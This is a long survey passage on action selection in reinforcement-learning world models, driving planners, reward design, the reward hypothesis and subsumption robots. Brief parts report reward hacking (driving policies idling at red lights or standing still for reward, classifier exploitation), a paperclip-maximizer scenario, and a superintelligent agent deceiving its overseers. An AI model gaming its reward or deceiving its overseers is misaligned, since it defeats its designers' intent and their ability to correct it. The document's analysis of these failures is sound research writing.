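TD-MPC2 uses its value estimate every time it acts. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, designed it for *continuous control*, where an action is a set of motor commands and not a choice from a list. Its world model never redraws an image. It predicts its own encoding of the next observation, together with reward and value:

$$L = \sum_t \lambda^t\big[\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\big]$$

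The first term is the error in the predicted encoding. CE is the *cross-entropy*, which here measures the error in the predicted reward and value, with each sorted into bins. The target $q_t$ is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. TD-MPC2 falls between MuZero and DreamerV3 because its model learns from predicting both the value and the next encoding.

To act, TD-MPC2 samples many short action sequences, some of them from a learned policy. It runs each through the world model and computes

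$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h \hat r_h + \gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H).$$

It then samples again, closer to the sequences that scored well, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Finally it carries out the first action and starts over from the new situation.

Suppose each plan is three steps long and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Plan A earns 0.2 at each step and ends in a state worth 1, for a score of 1.56. Plan B earns nothing along the way but ends in a state worth 2, for a score of 1.94, so TD-MPC2 chooses B. Without the final value, A would score higher and the robot would keep collecting small rewards nearby.

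Deleting the value estimates after training would not change DreamerV3's behavior. TD-MPC2 would plan only for rewards within its short planning horizon. MuZero would play much worse in Go, but the drop would be much smaller in Atari, where its policy can play adequately on its own.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks with the same settings throughout, and it outperformed DreamerV3 and other methods in all four task collections. DreamerV3 struggled most with fine manipulation, such as picking up and stacking objects. But on 20 simulated robot tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 when both received body measurements and beat it when both received images. Each team's comparison favours its own program. The two comparisons used different tasks and network sizes. Hansen's copy of DreamerV3 had about 20 million parameters, while Hafner's default has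 200 million.

Hansen and colleagues also trained one network on 80 tasks, using recordings from 240 single-task agents. The average score rose from 16 out of 100 with 1 million parameters to 71 with 317 million. Every part of this network, including the value function, takes a code for the current task as an input, so its value estimates are specific to each task.

### Dreamer 4: practising without touching the game

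DreamerV3 learned Minecraft by playing it, but learning through practice in the real environment would be slow and possibly dangerous for a physical robot. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which was trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the real game.

A transformer first learned to predict video from mouse and keyboard actions. In a second phase, the team added outputs that imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 separate tasks. In the final phase, they froze the transformer and trained only the policy and a new value output on imagined play. The value output learns from the same kind of target as DreamerV3's critic. The policy loss uses only the sign of the advantage:

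$$L = \tfrac12\,\overline{\ln\pi}_{\,\text{worse}} - \tfrac12\,\overline{\ln\pi}_{\,\text{better}} + 0.3\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{prior}})$$

The bars are averages over imagined actions that turned out worse or better than the value output predicted. Ignoring the size of the advantage gives all tasks equal weight, even if their rewards are on different scales. The last term keeps the policy near sensible behaviour by measuring how far it has moved from the policy that imitates humans.

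Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in Minecraft in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, using mouse and keyboard controls. It was the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a policy built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained purely by imitation. Training inside the learned model helped most with the hardest items.

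The team also tried to keep the agent's task from distorting its predictions. The parts of the transformer that predict video have no access to the task, so asking for a diamond doesn't directly make the model predict one. They also avoided training video prediction on clips selected for success, because that would have made the model predict success too often.

The model learned most of what it knew by watching video. Given the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. In another test, the model was given actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but it predicted their effects fairly well in two other regions that it knew only from video.

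### LeCun's proposal: minimizing a cost

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also argued for learning mostly by observation, but he kept a single number in charge of behaviour. In LeCun (2022), *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that number is a cost, which the agent tries to keep low:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The $\mathrm{IC}_i$ are *intrinsic costs*, which engineers build in and which training can't change. LeCun's examples for a robot include overloaded joints, low battery and the pain of nearby humans. The $\mathrm{TC}_j$ are learned critics that predict future intrinsic costs, so they are value functions with the sign reversed. A module called the *configurator* sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the current task.

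To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. Because every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the total, and use this to improve the sequence step by step. It carries out the first action, then plans again. It also stores states with the costs that followed them, and the critic trains on these pairs. A fast policy can learn to copy the planner's results, much as AlphaGo Zero's policy learned from its search.

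LeCun wants the intrinsic costs fixed so that the agent can't drift into bad behaviour. But their weights are adjustable, and a weight of zero would switch off an intrinsic cost. He warns that complex adjustments could make the basic drives, including the safety guardrails, hard to control, and suggests only simple weighting for them. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" module, since he does not specify how it would break a task into subgoals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of making crêpes, in which a high-level plan would set a subgoal such as properly mixed ingredients and a lower-level planner would find the hand movements.

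The best-known system built from the proposal implements only part of it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned by predicting hidden parts of a video as learned representations instead of pixels, an approach LeCun calls a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). The team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, without labels for tasks, rewards or success.

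To give the robot arm a job, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions $a$ that minimize

$$E(a) = \lVert P(a;\,s,z) - z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_1$$

which is the distance between the predicted code after the actions and the code of the goal picture. ($s$ is the arm's position and $z$ the code of the current camera image.) The arm picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that were not in the training data. V-JEPA 2 thus chooses actions by a single number at run time, but it has no built-in drives and no critic. It has no configurator either. For pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures and fixed how many steps the robot would spend on each.

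The planning is slow, at about 16 seconds per action, though *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that planning with generated video took about four minutes. Newer systems try to reduce the search. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model that can either act directly or use its own action proposals to guide a plan. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited" and brings back a value function to guide the plan. Many of the tests are still small. *Hamiltonian JEPA* (Zoabi, Ali and Wolf, 2026) compares its model with others on four control benchmarks, and the largest gain was from 79.3% to 91.9% on a task with cubes.

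### Someone has to supply the reward

None of these world models produces a goal by itself. People chose DreamerV3's 12 milestones. For Dreamer 4, they turned events in the recordings into rewards for 20 tasks, and during the diamond test they also gave it a fixed list of tasks to attempt in order. Its value function estimates progress on the current task, but the next task comes from the list rather than from a learned value.

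Hansen and colleagues note that a reward can be any measure of task completion, such as a success label, a human preference or the distance to a goal. They regard large-scale training on such measures as an open problem and warn that a badly specified reward can have results that are hard to foresee.

In 2026, robotics researchers still often build a separate reward for each task. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which adapts robot policies inside a world model, uses demonstrations to train a success classifier for each task. The policy gets a reward of 1 for each imagined step that the classifier accepts. Learned networks produce both the imagined states and the rewards, so a policy could in principle improve its score by finding imagined states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

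The world model's errors are another problem. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that they compound along the sequences the policy chooses, and that a fixed model fails most often in situations that only the updated policy reaches. World-VLA-Loop, one system the paper describes, therefore keeps retraining the world model on what the updated policy does. The *Dream to Remember* team trained no reward for a second world model because they judged that model too inaccurate to optimize a policy inside it.

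## Vehicle and robot planners that add many costs into one number

A self-driving car should reach its destination, avoid collisions, obey the traffic rules and keep its passengers comfortable. Classical planners turn each of these aims into a cost, combine the costs into one number and look for the trajectory with the best total. (A *trajectory* is a path with a time for every point on it.) The planner repeats four steps, often ten times a second:

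1. Predict how nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move.
2. Generate candidate trajectories.
3. Score each candidate for collisions, progress, comfort and rule-following.
4. Start driving along the best one, then begin again from the new situation.

TD-MPC2 runs a similar loop, but it learns its reward predictions and value estimates, whereas engineers write a classical planner's scoring formula by hand. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe writing this formula as the main difficulty of the classical method, because it is hard to produce human-like driving this way and engineers spend enormous effort tuning the formula.

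### How PDM-Closed drives

Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,282 hours of recorded driving in Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It puts a planner in charge of a simulated car for 15 seconds at a time and scores each drive:

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{5T + 5P + 4L + 2C}{16}$$

$T$ stands for keeping a safe time gap to other road users, $P$ for progress along the route, $L$ for respecting the speed limit and $C$ for comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The multipliers $m_i$ are normally 1, but one of them falls to 0 if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or makes no progress. Some milder violations reduce a multiplier to 0.5.

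Suppose the car comes up behind a slow cyclist. Following at a distance earns 0.6 for progress and full marks for the rest, so the score is 0.875. Squeezing past earns full progress but leaves an unsafe gap, so the score is 0.69. Hitting the cyclist gives 0, however good the rest of the drive was, because the collision term multiplies the average. If avoiding collisions were instead a fifth item in the average, with a weight of 5, a crash would lower the score by at most 5/21 of the maximum, and a planner could make up for it with progress and comfort.

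Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, designed the planner PDM-Closed for this benchmark. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following a lane that is more than twenty years old:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big[1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\big]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ a safety margin. The constants $a$ and $\delta$ set how hard the car accelerates and how sharply it eases off near the target speed. On an open road the car speeds up towards $v_0$, and it brakes as the gap shrinks towards the safety margin.

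IDM computes one response and never compares alternatives. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidates by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, in each of three positions (the centre of the lane and one metre to either side). It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming everyone else will keep their present speed and direction. It then rates the candidates with a formula close to nuPlan's own and picks the highest-scoring one.

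In traffic that reacts to the car, IDM alone scored 77 out of 100 and PDM-Closed scored 92. PDM-Closed's score fell to 86 without the forecast of other road users, to 88 without the range of speeds, and to 89 without the sideways offsets. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. Most of the learned planners were trained to predict where a human driver would go, and small errors in such predictions can build up until the car drifts off the road.

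PDM-Closed had an advantage because it chose its trajectories by nearly the same formula that nuPlan used to grade them. All the planners received exact positions for other road users and a detailed map, which a real car may not have.

PDM-Closed overrides the score with an emergency stop if even the best candidate would collide within two seconds. Some override is needed because the formula gives every serious crash a zero, so it doesn't rank a bad crash above a worse one.

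*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested nuPlan planners on rarer situations, such as jaywalkers and parked cars that block the lane. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, which was still the best result. It got past the parked car in the easiest of ten overtaking scenarios, which had no oncoming traffic. Better weights would probably not improve its overtaking, because all 15 candidates stay within a metre of the lane's centre and the scoring formula can only choose among them.

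### Ranking the rules instead of weighing them

The nuPlan formula puts its aims on two levels, with penalties above everything else, but a *rulebook* can have any number of levels. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates a requirement, and a rulebook specifies which rules take priority over others. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ violates less.

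Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past inside the lane, or swing wide across the lane boundary. The top rule is not to get stuck, so the car has to pass. If staying in the lane ranks next, the car squeezes past. If keeping clear of obstacles ranks next, it swings wide. The rulebook can also leave these two rules unranked, and then either route is acceptable and engineers can rank them later. Engineers don't have to decide how many centimetres of clearance a lane violation is worth, because the rulebook ranks rules instead of adding up their costs.

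Rulebooks also handle situations where every option is bad. One of Censi's example rules measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will slow down as much as possible.

Priorities can vary with the vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above the rules of the road and briefly drive against traffic. It also describes an algorithm that starts from a default rulebook and swaps the priorities of groups of rules until the rulebook best matches people's judgements about pairs of trajectories.

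*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats the weighted sum as a special case in which all rules have equal rank. A *lexicographic* order is the opposite extreme, in which every rule has its own rank and a lower rule only decides between trajectories that tie on all the higher ones.

Strict priority ignores how much is at stake. If a rule against speeding outranks progress, the car should accept an hour's delay to avoid spending one second above the limit. Designers can soften this with thresholds, for example by counting a clearance violation only when the car comes closer than a set distance, but choosing the thresholds can be as hard as choosing weights.

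### Training a driver on a simple reward

Adding up many terms causes different problems when the sum is a training reward. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) studied Roach, a popular learned driver for the CARLA simulator. Roach's reward adds separate terms for matching a desired speed, position and orientation, and hand-written rules compute these targets at each moment.

At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies therefore learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward during the next red one. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down when approaching green lights.

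CaRL's reward pays for one thing, the percentage of the route completed during each step:

$$r_t = \mathrm{RC}_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

Each factor $p_t$ is normally 1, but breaking a softer rule, such as the speed limit, lowers it and reduces the reward. A major infraction ends the attempt, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route. The extra penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise. The total reward for a route is at most 100, so the car gains nothing by waiting.

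Jaeger and colleagues used PPO to train policies with each reward at two batch sizes. A batch is the set of simulated steps that the method averages over before each update. With batches of 256, the policies trained with Roach's reward drove better, with an average driving score of 34 against 21 for the simple reward. With batches of 1,024, the average score with Roach's reward fell to 2. The car often stood still, which kept its position and orientation rewards high. The average score with the simple reward rose to 38.

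Larger batches make it practical to run many simulators at once. After 300 million training steps, CaRL scored 64. On the same test, Think2Drive, a driving system that uses DreamerV3's method, scored 7, and a rule-based planner with inside knowledge of the test scenarios scored 73.

Roach's reward differs from CaRL's both in summing its terms and in including detailed hints about how to drive, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of summing. It is evidence against a particular kind of elaborate reward. CaRL relies on a single number as much as Roach does, but its number is harder to raise without driving well.

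On nuPlan, CaRL comes close to PDM-Closed without scoring any candidates at run time. Its small network outputs an action in 14 milliseconds, while PDM-Closed takes 104 milliseconds.

| Planner | How it chooses | Reactive traffic | Recorded traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | Imitates human driving | 72 | 73 | Dauner and colleagues |
| IDM | Follows one formula | 77 | 76 | Dauner and colleagues |
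| Diffusion Planner | Imitates human driving | 83 | 90 | Jaeger and colleagues |
| CaRL | Uses a policy trained on reward | 91 | 91 | Jaeger and colleagues |
| PDM-Closed | Scores 15 candidates | 92 | 93 | Dauner and colleagues |

CaRL has only driven in simulation, and Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars to future work.

### End-to-end driving keeps the formula

PDM-Closed and CaRL both receive a ready-made description of the scene. *End-to-end* driving instead trains one network to turn camera images and other sensor data into a trajectory. This removes most of the hand-written planner, but researchers still use the planner's scoring formula to test these networks and often to train them.

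*NAVSIM* (2024) adapted PDM-Closed's scoring function into a benchmark for end-to-end driving:

$$\text{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC penalizes collisions that the car causes and DAC penalizes leaving the drivable area. EP is progress, TTC is the safe time gap and $C$ is comfort. The weights seem to matter little for ranking good systems, since the top three entries in the 2024 competition kept their places when the organizers weighted EP, TTC and $C$ equally. The second version of the score, given in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), also multiplies by penalty terms for driving direction and traffic lights.

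SparseDriveV2 scores candidate trajectories much as a classical planner does, but with a learned network. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the benchmark's score both to build its training reward and to evaluate the result.

These networks now outscore the planner that supplied the formula. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports that the camera-based network DrivoR scores 94.6, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed. Human drivers score about 95. But the test covers only four seconds, during which other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. As *S2Planner* (2026) explains, the network proposes one trajectory and can't revise it, so the score doesn't measure performance on longer drives in which traffic reacts to the car.

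### What a weighted sum can't select

Suppose a planner has three routes and rates each for speed and comfort. The first scores (1, 0), the second (0, 1) and the third (0.4, 0.4). If speed has a weight of $w$ and comfort a weight of $1-w$, the totals are

$$w, \qquad 1-w, \qquad 0.4.$$

The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the third route never wins. It is still *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that neither of the other routes beats it on both speed and comfort, and a passenger who wants some of each may well prefer it. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because the planner jumps from one extreme route to the other when $w$ passes 0.5. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows the same jump on a whole curve of options that bends inwards.

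*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) describes an indoor robot for which no choice of weights in the summed cost produces the route between the obstacles.

Adding the ratings causes this problem, and other ways of combining them into one number avoid it. The third route wins if the routes are ranked by their worse rating (0, 0 and 0.4) or by the product of their ratings (0, 0 and 0.16). When options have costs instead of ratings, a planner can minimize the largest weighted cost, and with suitable weights it can select any Pareto-optimal option.

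It also matters whether the passenger cares about each trip or about the long-run average. Tossing a coin between the first two routes gives an average of 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for comfort, which beats the third route on both. The weighted sum never picks the third route, but this is a drawback only for a passenger who doesn't want half of all trips to be miserable.

No single number can represent a lexicographic order when the quantities vary continuously. Suppose that less harm always comes first and a shorter travel time only breaks ties. At each level of harm, the fastest and slowest trips need different numbers, so each level occupies an interval on the number line. These intervals can't overlap, because a trip with less harm must always rank higher. But there are uncountably many levels of harm, and the number line has room for only countably many separate intervals. *Multi-Objective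 Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) concludes that no method of combining costs into one number can find the lexicographic best in continuous problems. The problem doesn't arise for a short list like PDM-Closed's 15 candidates, because we can rank them and number them from worst to best.

### Can one number express every goal?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in his *reward hypothesis* that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal over time. *Reward is Enough* extends the idea from goals to intelligence. Silver and his co-authors accept that an agent may have several objectives, but argue that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

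Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises and that no single number captures a lexicographic order. They also argue that animals have no fixed exchange rate between food and water, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a reward can depend on the animal's current state, including how hungry it is. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes this point even though it criticizes the reward hypothesis.

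Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for goals that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions will do. For all four policies to be optimal, every direction has to be equally good on every square. But then zigzagging is optimal too, so no Markov reward can express this goal.

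Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. Under nearly every condition, some of the tasks had no matching reward. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

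Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They start from preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

1. **Completeness**, as defined earlier, but for preferences between gambles.
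2. **Transitivity**, likewise.
3. **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative outcome is identical.
4. **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor for that step.

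The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. On their own they already guarantee a reward, but one that may depend on the entire history. The fifth makes it Markov. If $u$ is the utility of a history and $t$ is the added step, the fifth axiom amounts to

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The factor can shrink a preference between two futures but can't reverse it.

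The robot on the grid breaks this axiom. After a step north it should prefer going north again to going east, but after a step east it should prefer going east again. If the robot's description of its situation includes the direction it last moved in, a Markov reward can penalize every change of direction. Much of what a Markov reward can't express therefore depends on information the designer left out of that description.

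Constraints cause a deeper conflict. Bowling and colleagues give an example that fits the delivery robot mentioned earlier, which maximizes parcels delivered while keeping its expected safety score at or above a minimum, here 0. Suppose a fast run delivers 1 parcel with a safety score of −1, and a careful run delivers none with a score of +1. Plan A chooses between the two runs by coin toss, and plan B always takes the fast run. Plan A delivers half a parcel on average with an expected safety score of 0. Plan B scores −1, which violates the constraint, so the robot should choose A.

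Suppose that on half of all days, someone else decides that the run will be careful. Plan A then averages 0.25 parcels with a safety score of 0.5. Plan B averages 0.5 parcels with a score of 0, which is allowed, so the robot should now choose B. Days on which the robot's choice made no difference have reversed its preference, which violates independence.

Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on whether we consider such a goal reasonable. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate treat multi-objective and risk-averse goals as natural, prove that Markov rewards can't express them, and reject the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues prove which requirements such goals violate and leave the reader to judge those requirements. The two papers' mathematical results are compatible.

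### Can a system learn from one number?

A system may fail to learn even from a suitable reward. In CaRL's experiments with Roach's reward, the same training method produced a passable driver or a useless one, depending on the batch size. The theorems of Abel and Bowling don't cover such failures, because they concern which behaviour a reward ranks highest, and Abel and colleagues explicitly set learning aside.

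In a forum post about their reply, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a learning problem with the more flexible ways of combining objectives. Suppose an agent must maximize one objective as long as the total for a second reaches a threshold. The second total can rise above the threshold and later fall below it, so the combined reward is unknown until the attempt ends. The agent gets zero reward at every step before then, which makes it hard to work out which actions helped. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it can give a reward at each step.

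One proposal is to give the agent a separate reward for each objective. The agent learns to predict the return for each one and chooses actions by combining the predictions with a *utility function* supplied by its users. If priorities change, the users can change the function, and an agent that has learned policies for a range of priorities can adapt almost at once. An agent trained only on the combined reward would have to relearn its policy. Leela's chess network has a small version of this advantage because engineers can change how much a draw counts without retraining it.

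The method takes more computation, especially with many objectives, and researchers have studied it much less. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley estimate that it accounts for under 1% of reinforcement learning research. Developers who train language models on several rewards at once face a similar choice about when to combine them.

### Is maximizing one number dangerous?

The safety argument would apply even if one number could express every goal and systems learned from it easily. *Reward is Enough* describes an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, the agent might learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or found a corporation. Silver and his co-authors offer this as a sign of how much intelligence a simple reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the *paperclip maximizer*, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent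 machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources.

Some researchers argue that designers should give an agent separate objectives for safety, law and ethics alongside its main task. A self-driving car, for instance, has to balance travel time and energy against harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. Its engineers are usually not ethicists or lawyers, so other people need to be able to see the trade-off and correct it. With separate objectives, the car could report which trade-off led to an accident and how it would have acted under a different one. It could also hand a decision to a person, or shut down safely, when it faces a trade-off that nobody anticipated.

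But the agent that Vamplew and colleagues propose still combines its predictions into one number before it acts, so it maximizes a single quantity just as the pebble collector does. Listing rewards separately doesn't restore an objective that the designers forgot. A designer could also discourage harm without separate rewards, by subtracting a heavy penalty for it from the pebble reward. The argument is stronger on correction, because people can inspect and change a trade-off that the agent keeps explicit.

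There is little experimental evidence either way. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that in their earlier work on avoiding side effects, finding a safe policy sometimes took much more tuning with a single reward than with several. They and their co-authors also concede that separate objectives would not guarantee control over a superintelligent agent, which might deceive its overseers.

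## Robots built from layered behaviours with no central value

A planner's scores depend on how accurately it models its surroundings, and computing them takes time. In the mid-1980s both problems badly limited mobile robots. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes the standard design of the time, in which a robot built a model of the world from sensor readings, searched that model for a plan, and then carried the plan out. Planning was so slow that the world often changed before the robot moved.

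Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, dropped the central model and planner from his robots, which run many simple behaviours at once. Each behaviour has its own link from sensors to motors, and no part of the robot scores the alternatives.

### Allen crosses a room

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) calls this design the *subsumption architecture*. Allen, the first robot to use it, measures the distance to nearby objects with a ring of 12 sonars. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 sends it toward distant places.

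Each layer is a network of small programs, or modules, which send short messages along fixed wires and share no memory. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by replacing the messages going into a module (*suppression*) or blocking the messages coming out (*inhibition*). Both effects wear off after a set time, so the lower layer regains control when the higher one stops sending messages.

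With only layer 0 running, the robot Allen sits in an open space until someone approaches. One module treats each object in sonar range as a repulsive force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, a second module sends the motors a heading away from the person. A third halts the robot whenever something is straight ahead. Two people can therefore herd Allen through a doorway.

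Layer 1 picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. Its Avoid module combines that heading with the pushes from layer 0, which we can write as

$$\mathbf{F} = \mathbf{h} - \sum_i \frac{k}{d_i^2}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is an arrow in the desired direction, $d_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$, $\mathbf{u}_i$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing at it, and $k$ sets the strength of the pushes. Suppose $k$ and the length of $\mathbf{h}$ are both 1, and Allen is heading north with a chair to the north-east. If the chair is two metres away, Allen veers 12 degrees to the west. At one metre it veers 67.5 degrees. Avoid's output suppresses the simpler command to run away, since it already takes the obstacles into account.

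Layer 2 uses the sonars to find a distant open spot and sends Avoid a heading towards it. This heading suppresses the random ones. If people step in front of Allen, it swerves around them and carries on.

No part of Allen, Brooks's robot, compares the value of exploring with that of wandering. Brooks gave exploring priority when he wired layer 2 to Avoid's input. He also chose the strength of the pushes and the few thresholds that determine the balance between safety and progress.

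The sum of forces is the closest thing Allen has to a score, but it covers only the current heading and the obstacles in range, and doesn't estimate what will happen next. Sometimes a sonar error makes Allen choose a goal behind a wall. It then drives forward until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancel out, and stops. Allen never determines that the wall blocks the way. It escapes because another module starts a new scan whenever the robot has been idle for a few seconds.

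The evidence from 1986 is modest. The robot Allen spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. It avoided obstacles without hitting any, though Brooks admits that the moving ones had "been careful to move slowly".

### Herbert picks up a can

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes a more ambitious robot. Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert to roam offices and take empty soda cans from people's desks. Herbert's behaviours send each other no messages at all. Each reads the sensors and sends commands to a fixed network, which determines whose commands reach the motors. Picking up a can goes like this:

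1. A laser scanner detects a can-like shape, and one behaviour drives the robot until its arm is lined up with the can.
2. The wheels stop. The arm behaviours monitor the wheels, and start moving the arm when the wheels are still.
3. Sensors on the hand locate the can, and the arm moves until there is a finger on either side of it.
4. The can breaks an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closes.
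5. The arm pulls back.

Each step in this list changes something in the world that triggers the next behaviour, and no program in Herbert contains the list itself. If a person puts a can between Herbert's fingers, the hand closes and the arm pulls back, even though the first three steps never happened. Herbert never estimates how close it is to getting a can.

### Why Brooks built robots this way

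Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps checking its sensors has no internal model that can go out of date, and it can react at once because it doesn't run a planner before acting.

Layers also make a robot more robust. If layer 2 fails to produce a heading in time, Allen still wanders and avoids obstacles. Engineers can build the robot in stages, testing one layer thoroughly and then adding the next without altering the first. Brooks's team built the six-legged robot Genghis this way. Its first layers made it stand up and then walk without sensing anything, and later ones adapted its steps to rough ground and made it follow people by their body heat. Genghis has no central model of its body, or even of a single leg.

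Such robots need very little computing power. The control program for Squirt, a 50-gram robot that hides in dark corners and creeps towards places where it has heard noise, takes up 1,300 bytes.

### The trouble with wiring many layers

Gat found no record of Herbert ever retrieving a can from start to finish without a fault, and no subsumption robot had matched its abilities by 1998. Hartley and Pipitone's 1991 experiments, which Gat quotes, suggest one likely reason. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour can force engineers to redesign the whole controller. Sometimes the lower layer should also override the higher one, which the scheme doesn't allow.

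Hartley and Pipitone argued that Herbert's method of communicating through the world didn't solve this, because very similar situations can call for different actions. For instance, stationary wheels could mean a robot has reached a can or that something is blocking it. Brooks himself listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem.

Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, also searched for small objects and brought them back. Their higher layers gave the lower layers input or advice instead of overriding their results. According to Gat, who developed a rival to subsumption, both robots ran dozens of trials without failing, though Herbert's task was harder. Gat describes no central score in these robots either, so Herbert's unreliability is better evidence against joining behaviours by suppression than against having no value estimate.

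### Tasks that the senses can't settle

Even a perfectly wired robot might have limits. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepts that a surprising amount of activity resembles a jigsaw puzzle. A player can tell whether a piece fits by looking and trying, and a correctly placed piece never causes trouble later, so the player doesn't need to think ahead.

Making tea for guests is different because someone has to know how many people are coming and check that there are enough cups before pouring. Kirsh gives other examples of tasks that depend on facts that aren't in view: predicting what another person will do, preparing for a distant danger, following advice, or working out how much paper it takes to wrap a package. He argues that these tasks need concepts, meaning internal representations that a system can combine and reason about.

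Brooks's robot Toto is a partial answer to this, because it can travel to places it can't currently sense. Whenever Toto recognizes a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a separate behaviour starts to represent that place and links itself to the behaviours for neighbouring places. When a person selects a destination, activation spreads from it through these links and guides the robot there. This resembles how the reward at the end of the five-square corridor spread back to the earlier squares. Toto may therefore have something close to a run-time value estimate, spread across many small programs and limited to one destination at a time, although Brooks doesn't describe it that way.

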